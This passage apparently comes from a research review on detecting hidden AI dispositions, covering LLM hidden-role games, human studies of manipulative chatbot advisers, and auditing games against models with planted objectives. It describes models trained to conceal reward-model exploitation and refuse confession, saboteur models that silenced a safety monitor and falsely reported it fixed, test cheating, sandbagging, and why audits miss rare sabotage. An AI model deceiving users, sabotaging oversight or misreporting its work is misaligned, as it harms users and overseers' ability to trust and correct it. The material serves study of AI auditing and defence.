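The evidence suggests that detecting and deceiving are different skills, so developers may not be able to estimate how well a model would spot deception from how well it deceives. He and colleagues rated each model separately on both sides of every hidden-role game, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The two ratings differed by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases.

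Stronger models were much better than weaker ones at finding the hidden players but hardly better at blending in. In The Resistance, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of any model on the majority side, 1296, but a middling 1076 as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest majority rating, 603, but a spy rating of 1050, close to GPT-5-mini's. In Undercover, the models' majority ratings ranged from 815 to 1521, while their minority ratings ranged from 781 to 995.

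Bauer found a similar split in Secret Hitler, where the two reasoning models were the best at identifying roles but worse than others at concealing their own, partly because their private reasoning sometimes slipped into the public chat. By contrast, Milkowski and Weninger cite an earlier study of Among Us by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) as showing that reasoning models are often good at deceiving but lag at detecting deception.

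These results may conflict because a model's success at deceiving depends on the observer. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini. A deception score from one set of opponents is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do against better observers. A leak of private reasoning is also a fault that a software fix might remove.

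### What helps observers

Bauer tested whether Llama 3.3 70B identified roles better when it wrote out its reasoning before acting, or when it kept a running memory of its thoughts and choices. It got 43.1% of roles right with neither, 43.0% with written reasoning, 38.8% with memory and 37.5% with both. Memory may have lowered accuracy because early misjudgements stayed in it and influenced every later round.

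To test memory across games, He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten games against itself, read the full records, including the other players' hidden moves, and write a playbook for future games. In Werewolf, the playbook raised the villagers' win rate from 63% to 72%, but it raised the werewolves' from 37% to 67%. Over three games, the majority side gained an average of 26 Elo points, with a confidence interval from −46 to +104, so the playbooks may not have helped observers. A single playbook based on all three games lowered the majority side's rating by 97 points. The lessons were apparently either too specific to one game or too general to be useful in any.

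More context can also raise a model's accuracy while barely improving its ability to tell true messages from deceptive ones. In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to label 2,384 messages from 20 human games of Avalon as true or deceptive. Its accuracy was 37.8% when it saw only the message and 69.5% when it also saw all the earlier messages from the game. But 82% of the messages were true, so labelling every message "true" would have scored 82%. *Balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on true messages and on deceptive ones, rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

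These figures imply that Gemini flagged about 74% of deceptive messages and 70% of true ones without the history, and about 26% and 21% with it. The history made Gemini less likely to flag messages of either kind, but almost no better at telling deceptive messages from true ones. The task was very hard. Both sides have reasons to lie in this version of Avalon, and even Clay and colleagues had difficulty labelling the messages.

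Training has produced the clearest improvement. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 games of simplified Avalon. The model plays an investigator on the good side and must name the two evil players among the other four, so a random guess is right 16.7% of the time. For each player, it explains the evidence first as if the player were good and then as if they were evil, gives a level of suspicion, and states what the player probably believes. If it strongly suspects a player, it also writes what that player wants it to believe. The best version also learned to identify the tactic behind each remark, such as cherry-picking or a reverse accusation.

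Saad and colleagues then compared it with current frontier models on 25 new games.

| Model | Games with both evil players named |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained (better of two prompts) | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

All of these scores are far above chance, but 25 games are too few to rank the models. The 95% interval is 52% to 86% for 18 correct and 30% to 67% for 12 correct.

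The gain also depended on what the training rewarded. Saad and colleagues first rewarded the model for, among other things, filling in all its explanations. A version trained this way named both evil players in 48% of the games, no more than before training. They then rewarded accurate explanations and higher suspicion of evil players than of good ones, and the figure rose to 72%. Asking a model to track beliefs is apparently not enough unless something also makes those beliefs more accurate.

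These games are more artificial than the others in this section. A program decided the mission results in advance, and language models wrote each player's remarks from instructions that specified the player's role, tactic and skill. The mission results alone were enough to identify the evil pair in only 12 of the 250 games. Choosing at random among the pairs that fitted the results would succeed about 32% of the time. The observers must therefore have got much of their information elsewhere, mainly from the dialogue. But when a model is asked to write a line of "gaslighting", the tactic may be easier to recognise than it would be in a real game.

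In 20 games between people, the trained models identified evil players round by round better than the untrained one did. But in their final verdicts, different trained versions named exactly the right pair in 20–47% of games, compared with 20% or 40% for the untrained model, depending on the prompt.

### Permission to bluff

The rules in all of these studies call for lying, so an observer that catches a werewolf may still miss a model that deceives people when nobody has asked it to.

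The role a player is dealt may not change how it behaves. In Bauer's study, R1 Distill won 97% of its games as Hitler. Bauer explains that Hitler's best strategy is to act like the most agreeable liberal at the table, which language models tend to do anyway. An observer who called this player a liberal would be marked wrong, even though the player may have acted just as a liberal would.

Games where deception is optional come closer to testing a model's own tendencies. SocialGym includes one, based on the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. Merchants choose whether to carry legal goods or contraband, and can offer the sheriff a bribe. The sheriff then decides whether to inspect the bag. No player is secretly assigned to smuggle, so the model makes that choice itself. The table shows the percentage of bags that contained contraband.

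| Merchant | All bags | Bags with a bribe | Bags without a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 62 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 76 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 81 | 90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| Gemma3-4B | 6 | 19 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Under identical rules, the models ranged from almost never smuggling to almost always doing so. These are dispositions in the sense used here, and no dealt role explains the differences. A low smuggling rate doesn't necessarily reflect honesty, since a small model may pack an honest bag without considering the alternative. The signs of smuggling also differed, so a good observer would have to learn each merchant's habits. A bribe from GPT-5-mini almost always meant contraband, and no bribe meant an honest bag. A bribe from Qwen3-32B was of little use to the sheriff as evidence, because the bag nearly always held contraband anyway.

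The sheriffs showed little sign of using even the general link between bribes and contraband. Across all models, 85% of bags offered with a bribe held contraband, compared with 29% of the others, but sheriffs inspected 53% of the bags with a bribe and 55% of the rest. They may have known about the contraband and taken the bribe anyway, because accepting a bribe earned a sheriff more gold on average than an inspection did. To measure detection, experimenters would have to ask each sheriff, before the decision, how likely the bag was to contain contraband.

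A broken promise can be just as hard to interpret. In SocialGym's two games of shifting alliances, which have no secret roles, models often urged the others to vote a player out. GPT-5-mini then voted for that player itself 92% of the time, and Gemma3-4B only 59% of the time. He and colleagues found that weak models broke their word by voting for players whom nobody had named, which looks more like confusion than betrayal.

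Making deception optional answers only part of the objection. It shows that models differ in how readily they deceive when they have a choice, but the rules of a smuggling game still permit smuggling. A stricter test would give an agent a reason to deceive in a task whose rules forbid it, and compare how well the same observers detect forbidden and permitted deception.

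## People as observers of AI agents

A model playing Werewolf is told that another player is hiding a role, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets no warning that it may have a hidden disposition. Few experiments have tested how well people detect one without a warning. However, psychologists have long studied whether people can tell which strangers will cheat them, and their results give a baseline.

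### How well people judge other people

In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) put 105 students into groups of three strangers and had them talk for ten minutes. The students learned only afterwards that they would play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Each could keep $3 or give it to the other player, and the experimenters doubled any gift. The students then guessed what the others had done, earning $1 for each correct guess. Later, other students watched videos of the conversations and made the same guesses. Only some of these viewers knew about the game before they watched.

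| Who guessed | Correct guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Students, about how the others had treated them | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Students, about how the other two had treated each other | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| Viewers who did not know about the game | 55.7% | 51.4% |
| Viewers who knew about the game | 51.8% | 50.3% |

The last column adjusts for how often the players cooperated and how often each group guessed that they would. No group did reliably better than chance. The viewers who did not know about the game came closest (p = 0.06), but their advantage came entirely from 29 people judging the opposite sex, a pattern that Manson and colleagues had not predicted. Because 66% of the decisions were cooperative, anyone who answered "cooperated" every time would have been right more often than any of the four groups.

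The students seem to have judged others by their own behaviour. When they guessed how someone had treated them, 87% of their guesses matched how they had treated that person. People who guessed about the same decision agreed with each other no more often than chance, so apparently most of them did not rely on the same visible sign.

Schniter and Shields got a more positive result in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions* (2024). They filmed 94 students just before each chose to "split" or "take all" in a repeated game much like the prisoner's dilemma, and cut the films into silent clips of two or three seconds. Then 422 people from around the world guessed every player's choice. One group saw the clips, another saw photographs, a third saw only each player's gender, and a fourth saw only an identification number.

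People who had a clip, a photograph or a gender label did better than chance, but clips were no more useful than photographs, and photographs were no more useful than labels. The raters may have relied mostly on their beliefs about men and women. In the first round, 86% of the women and 61% of the men chose to split. Someone who guessed "split" for every woman and "take all" for every man would have a d′ of about 0.8 without seeing any faces, but would be right only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 74.5% for guessing "split" every time.

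Beliefs about groups don't help observers find a planted trait if experimenters randomly choose which copy of a model receives it. A record of past behaviour is more likely to help. Schniter and Shields showed raters what each player and their partner had done in the first round before the raters guessed what players did in the second, and accuracy rose in all four groups. The raters then expected more cooperation from pairs who had both split, and less when either player had taken everything.

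### Naming what an assistant promotes

In experiments with AI advisers, the hidden aim is usually to sell something or to change people's minds. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closest to asking people to identify the planted trait and scoring their answers. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot run by one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which products it had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the products they named that were promoted, or zero if they reported no bias.

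| How the system promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Mean detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, promoted books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

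The scores are low mainly because most people did not notice any bias. Only 22.3% reported bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, but 80.1% of the products they named were promoted ones. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the products they named were promoted ones. Naming products at random would be right about 20% of the time. The accuracy of those who noticed may overstate their skill, because a chatbot promoting certain books will talk about them most, so naming whatever it praised would often be correct.

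No group used a system that favoured nothing, so there is no true false-positive rate. The nearest substitute is the chatbot that only listed promoted books first. Its detection score implies that about 10% of its users reported bias. Treating that 10% as the false-positive rate gives a d′ of roughly 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot and 0.25 for the one told to be subtle about its aim. Users were thus only slightly able to tell that something was different, and the instruction to be subtle removed about half of that ability. The instruction also made the chatbot less persuasive.

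Participants who saw labels scored only 35.1% on average, even though the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have counted labelled promotion as bias. If so, the question partly measured what people call bias, and the other scores may also be too low. Asking which products the assistant had been trying to sell might have produced higher scores.

In an earlier experiment, a much larger share of people noticed the influence. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had people talk to a GPT-4-based shopping assistant that secretly favoured one of two products, then make a hypothetical choice between them. When asked, about 61% said that the assistant had tried to influence them. One-sided praise is probably easier to spot with only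 two products than in a large catalogue. Some of the 61% may also have been suspicious of shopping assistants in general and would have said the same about a neutral one.

Noticing the steering did not protect Werner and colleagues' participants much. Reversing its direction would have changed the choice of about 36% of all participants, and the effect was still significant among those who had noticed it. Recording only purchases would therefore have made many participants who detected the steering look as if they had missed it.

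### Noticing a hidden aim without being asked

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 233 people one of three AI advisers. The first tried to help the user. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of aim and a set of psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt. Some participants made financial decisions, such as what to buy, and others decided how to handle emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones.

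Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether the adviser had an ulterior motive, but some participants brought it up in their feedback.

| Adviser | Mentioned a hidden motive, financial | Mentioned a hidden motive, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 9.7% |

These figures measure spontaneous noticing and provide only weak evidence of how well people can detect being pushed. Some people may have felt pushed but not thought it worth mentioning, and others who had not considered the possibility might have answered correctly if prompted. The groups were also small, at about 39 people each, so 13.2% and 28.9% are roughly 5 and 11 people. The differences between the emotional groups were not statistically significant.

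Still, unlike most of the others, the study included an adviser with no hidden aim. Almost nobody accused it, so the mentions in the financial groups are probably real detections rather than general complaints about AI. The tactics seem to have made the adviser easier to notice but no more effective. Participants switched to a harmful financial option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative adviser. Most of them also found these advisers helpful. The share was 86.8% for the financial adviser with a hidden aim and 78.9% for the one with tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

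### What happens when people get a warning

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people resist a manipulative agent better when software points out its manipulation. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky investments. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM labelled the agent's manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words, and named the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. The others saw an ordinary chat window.

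Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's objective without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, or 78% less. The table shows some of their opinions of the agent, rated from 1 to 7 before they learned its real aim.

| Opinion | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
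| The agent was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |

On average, after at least seven messages with a manipulative agent, people leaned towards thinking that it meant well. The lower ratings with DISARM do not show that those participants were better at detection, because the interface showed them labels taken from the agent's private plan, in which the agent chose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply.

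Smith, Eslami and colleagues tried to label the tactic in each reply from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them. If researchers who know the list of tactics can't reliably agree on which one a reply uses, ordinary users can't be expected to name it. Users might still be able to work out the overall aim, because they can draw on evidence from the whole conversation.

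Before revealing the hidden incentive, Smith, Eslami and colleagues also asked participants to say in their own words what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. This is the right question for measuring detection, but the researchers treated the answers as exploratory and published no score for them. In a pilot with 12 people, participants often recognised an earlier version of the agent as manipulative without help, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. How well people detect such an agent therefore depends heavily on how the experimenters tune it.

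In a second experiment, people tried to flag manipulation as it happened. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot. For ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to include a "dark pattern", such as flattery, biased praise for one hotel or a made-up personal memory. Participants could click a flag beside any reply they thought contained one. Some read a briefing on dark patterns first, and some had a cartoon dog on the screen that barked when a classifier detected one.

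Participants in every group rarely flagged manipulative replies, and 80% flagged none of the ten. On average, they flagged 3.7% with no help and about 10% after a briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant. A barking dog whose warnings people could dismiss reduced how often they followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, although this group flagged only 4.3% of the manipulative replies. Its members may have seen no reason to flag what the dog had already pointed out, so the flags could understate what they noticed.

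Most of the manipulative replies contained detectable signs of manipulation. Two of the researchers read a sample of 150 replies without knowing which ones were written under instructions to manipulate. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and in 2 of the 99 others, for a d′ of about 3.2. Weak evidence therefore can't be the main reason for the participants' low scores, although it could be in the grid experiments where people did little better than chance at naming an agent's goal from its path.

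### The missing experiment

Very few studies have people name an AI agent's planted trait and then score their answers. Salvi and colleagues scored which products people named, but had no unbiased system for comparison. Werner and colleagues asked only whether there had been an attempt to influence the user. Sabour and colleagues included a neutral adviser but did not ask about motives. The DISARM experiment included a question about the agent's aim but has no published score. Poonsiriwong and colleagues scored individual messages, a different task from inferring the agent's aim.

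Filling the gap would take little work. The DISARM experiment adapted its agent from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o. The model had a harmful hidden incentive in some conversations, a benevolent one in others and none in the rest. The five kinds of incentive included making the user dependent on the assistant, collecting personal data and selling a product. Human annotators checked a sample of conversations to confirm that the model had followed its instructions.

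Shen and colleagues measured how far people's beliefs moved, which is a poor measure of detection because a person can recognize an agent's hidden aim and still find its argument convincing. The same design could easily measure detection if experimenters asked each participant how likely it was that the assistant had a hidden aim, and then which of the five kinds was most likely. If the five kinds were equally common, random guesses would be right 20% of the time. The conversations with no hidden incentive would provide a false-positive rate.

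### Why winning a game is not detection

People often do well in games against AI agents, but their win rates don't measure how well they detect the agents' dispositions. In So Long Sucker, a game of shifting alliances, players usually have to betray a partner to win. People playing it against language models won 88.4% of 605 games. They may have been good at detecting which model was about to betray them. They may also have made better moves or benefited when the models attacked one another. A player who expected betrayal from everyone could also do well, but would have a d′ of zero because they would treat loyal and disloyal partners alike.

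In a game decided by votes, a player who correctly identifies the hidden enemy can still lose if nobody else is convinced. Serrino and colleagues built a program that played Avalon online with and against people, and it outperformed human players both as a teammate and as an opponent. That result reflects performance in the whole game, where choosing teams and voting well matter as much as knowing who is evil. It does not show how often people recognised the program's role.

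The *Deception Chess* trial, in which human advisers stood in for AI, avoided this problem by asking the player afterwards which advisers had been honest. Experimenters could also pause any of these games at fixed points and privately ask each person for the probability that each opponent is hostile.

### Suspicion, trust and expertise

Players of hidden-role games know that somebody is lying, while most people in the advice experiments had no reason to think so. This lack of suspicion could explain low detection rates, but the evidence that a warning helps is mixed. In Salvi and colleagues' study, a warning combined with labels roughly doubled the detection score, though the labels alone could have caused the increase. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' briefing had no clear effect on flagging. In the small-talk study, viewers who knew what they would have to judge did no better than viewers who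 did not know.

Warnings may also lower people's threshold for accusing an agent without raising d′. The DISARM experiment can't rule this out, because every participant talked to a manipulative agent. The same warnings beside an honest agent's replies might have damaged trust in it just as much. Testing that would require showing some people false warnings about a harmless agent.

People may also miss manipulation because they trust AI by default, which would fit the high ratings they gave to manipulative advisers. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed its manipulative recommendations more often (r = 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (r = −0.33). However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust only after the conversations, so failing to notice manipulation may have made people more trusting.

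People were too suspicious of strangers in money games, although they apparently trusted AI advisers too much. Schniter and Shields' raters expected 59% of players to cooperate in the first round, when 74.5% did, and the video viewers in the small-talk study also underestimated cooperation. The setting probably explains much of the difference. A choice between "split" and "take all" makes selfishness an obvious possibility, while a helpful answer about hotels gives no hint that anyone else has an interest in the decision. If that is right, detection rates from games where the rules make a conflict of interest obvious will tend to overstate how often people notice a hidden aim in ordinary use.

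Two researchers found 88% of the manipulative replies in their sample, whereas the participants flagged a few per cent. This gap suggests that expertise matters a great deal, but the researchers had also helped to design the manipulations, had a written definition of each, and had nothing else to do, while the participants were trying to plan a holiday. Professional auditors have similar advantages, along with better tools. Giving ordinary people the definitions and the same 150 replies, with no holiday to plan, would show how much of the gap is due to skill and how much to attention.

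## Audits by expert teams and investigator agents

Researchers measure what professional auditors can find with their extra time and tools by running *auditing games*, in which a red team plants a trait in a model and a blue team tries to find it.

### How an auditing game runs

The red team trains the model and tells the auditors only what the rules allow about how it did so. The rules also set the auditors' access, which may be limited to conversation with the model or may include its activations and training data. The auditors then work until they reach a limit. In the games below, one human auditor had two hours, and one AI investigator could write 25,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Finally, the auditors submit a report, and the red team or a model that knows the answer grades it.

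The meaning of a successful audit depends on what the auditor has to report. An auditor who classifies models as saboteurs or harmless can be right by luck, but can also raise a false alarm by calling a harmless model a saboteur. Guessing the correct explanation for a model's odd behaviour is very unlikely, but an auditor asked for one already knows that there is something to explain.

### The hidden objective of March 2025

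Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the first large game of this kind. The game used the model by Marks and colleagues mentioned earlier, which exploits errors in a *reward model*, the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

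The only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models rate them highly, so its use of the other five was good evidence that it was pursuing high scores in general. The red team also trained it never to admit the reason for its behaviour.

Four teams examined the model, and three of them also received a sample of its training data. After the teams had investigated freely for a time, the red team showed them one of the model's 52 bad behaviours. They had to explain its root cause and list the others with the same cause. Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 behaviours, which nobody could have done by luck. In the fastest team, one researcher found the decisive evidence in 90 minutes.

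Talking to the model produced clues but did not reveal its hidden disposition. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replied that this added depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors made it begin a reply with what looked like private notes, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Teams made a breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the list of errors there, or ask the model for all the information it had about them.

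Only the team without training data failed. There was just one such team, so its failure could also have been due to its members or to bad luck, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. A real model's training data may also contain no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

The fastest team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until one turned out to concern errors in reward models. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked equally well, so the result was weaker evidence than it first seemed that the tool could extract knowledge the model was hiding.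 The autoencoder did better than the search when both started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. The search found only more recipes, while the active features included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they had caused the model to add the chocolate.

Some of the clues may also have depended on the particular model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. The original model had mentioned reward-model errors in 11.4% of samples when asked to continue a third-person description of its odd behaviour, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's messages. The Llama model, after training against confession, almost never mentioned them with either method. No teams audited it, so nobody knows whether they would have found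 its objective another way.

### Letting agents play the same game

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Skilled auditors are also scarce. An investigator agent can start the same game afresh any number of times, which lets researchers measure a success rate and change one tool at a time.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested an investigator agent on the model with the hidden objective. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of the gain may have come from having more attempts, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success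 43% of the time, though the pooling process still had to recognise which finding was right. The developers had also used this game while building the agent, so its scores may be higher than on an unfamiliar model.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave an agent a tool that translates a model's activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and a second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions that allow a better reconstruction earn a higher reward. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the tool to the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

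According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without training data found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they could inspect the model's activations in other ways. These low success rates support the idea that the human team without training data was at a disadvantage.

These percentages are not comparable with the 13% from 2025, because the agent and the grading differed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave credit for evidence from the model's activations, which they thought the earlier rubric had undervalued. They adjusted the new rubric until it agreed with two researchers' grades on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it probably favors the kind of tool they were testing.

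Investigator agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than those that could search the data from all stages. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages and looked mainly there, but the documents about reward models were in the first stage.

### An audit with harmless models

Every auditor in that game examined a model with a hidden objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also included harmless models. They wanted to know whether the audits Anthropic runs before releasing a model would notice one that was sabotaging the company.

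All five models came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic. One of the two harmless models was that version itself, and the other had further training on documents based on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage work at Anthropic and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the scratchpad and trained on the remaining replies.

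| Saboteur | Instruction behind its training replies | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and questions | Sabotage subtly | Internal coding tasks and questions |
| Documents and coding | Sabotage subtly | Internal coding tasks, plus documents describing the sabotage and a motive for it |
| Egregious | Do as much damage as possible | Internal coding tasks |

A check on other tasks confirmed that all three saboteur models sometimes committed blatant sabotage and that the harmless models never did. On coding tasks from ordinary users, the two subtle saboteurs sabotaged blatantly in less than 1% of responses.

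For the audit, an automated agent called Petri used about 700 different instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and simulated tasks. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time. The transcripts are better evidence than the score. In one, the model had to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It rewrote the functions that supplied the monitor's warning patterns so that they returned nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed. Another model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

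Bowman put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Those answers have a Brier score of about 0.10 at worst, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But they did not clear the harmless models. One had given a plainly false report while acting as a monitor, and in a real audit such warning signs would have led to more investigation.

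Without Bowman, the automated audit would have caught only the egregious saboteur. Petri almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall reports, and the two models' average scores looked like those of the harmless models. Rare events barely change an average. If 990 transcripts score 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour and 10 transcripts score 10, the average is only 2.08. The harmless models also misbehaved in scattered ways, which made the difference even harder to see. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

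Reading a model's worst transcripts works when the model occasionally does something blatant. It would be much less useful if the model often did slightly poor work, because any single instance could be an honest mistake. Auditors would then have to compare average performance, which Treutlein and colleagues say their agents do not yet do effectively.

The saboteurs were also easier to catch than the researchers had intended. They had no training in hiding from auditors, and their sabotage spread to some coding tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Expert auditors did much worse in the sandbagging game mentioned earlier, where models concealed their abilities.

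### Fifty-six models and one investigator

AuditBench allows comparisons across many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, as the investigator. It could always chat normally with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Each figure in the table comes from 896 audits, 16 on each of 56 models.

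| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's summaries of its own conversations with the model | 30.9% |
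| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator could suggest a theme for them. The techniques provided no benefit on average when the investigator had to write each prompt itself.

Success rates varied widely between models. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% of audits of those that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool, plain-text continuation, reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. It probably works so well on the models trained on documents because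 continuing plain text resembles the way they learned the behaviour.

On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testing only on the document-trained models would have made the tools look far more effective than they are.

Detection also depended on the behaviour being investigated. With chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. Petri's summaries lowered the animal welfare figure to 37 and raised the figure for agreeing with mistakes to 41, so a tool that seems to hurt detection on average can still help with particular traits.

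Wang and colleagues found similar variation among their medical models. Without access to activations, the auditor succeeded more often on models whose outputs stated their bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). All three tools for examining activations helped the auditor find racial biases, but one made it worse at finding age biases.

### Asking instead of watching

AuditBench's model that favours Anthropic researchers shows how much it helps to choose the right situation. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat alone. The most effective tool had the model write the user's messages. These imagined users often said that they worked at Anthropic, which reflected the model's training. The investigator then posed as a researcher from different companies and compared the responses. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of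 another. Someone reading transcripts from ordinary users might never have seen the trigger.

The improvement from batches also suggests that the variety of questions matters, since the techniques stayed the same. The auditor does not have to ask the questions. Bowman relied mainly on transcripts that Petri had already produced, using situations it had chosen to bring out bad behaviour.

This advantage over passive observers, such as the people who watched agents move around a grid, is hard to measure because those experiments used different agents, traits and scoring. A direct test would have two investigators guess the same trait of a model, one with free use of the model and the other with only a fixed set of its ordinary conversations.

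### Why useful evidence can fail to help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence about a behaviour without making the investigator more likely to identify it. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three causes.

Investigators often leave a tool unused or use it poorly. In two thirds of the audits where they could have the model continue plain text, they never did so. The batch version of the tool reliably revealed behaviours that investigators found in only about 15% of audits. When they could choose the first words of the model's reply, they often picked words that it would probably have written anyway.

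A tool can also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as those with chat alone. Half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators without the summaries almost never raised. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

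Investigators may also fail to think of the right explanation, as when they mistook growing enthusiasm for flattery. Another AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators did not connect these features to the cheating and asked general questions about puzzles and code.

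Some of these failures may be due to the investigator rather than the tools. Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using tools. But the same problem appeared in the other audits. Petri flagged sabotage in individual transcripts but left it out of the summary, and the agents with all the training data searched the wrong part of it.

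### Making a model describe its own trait

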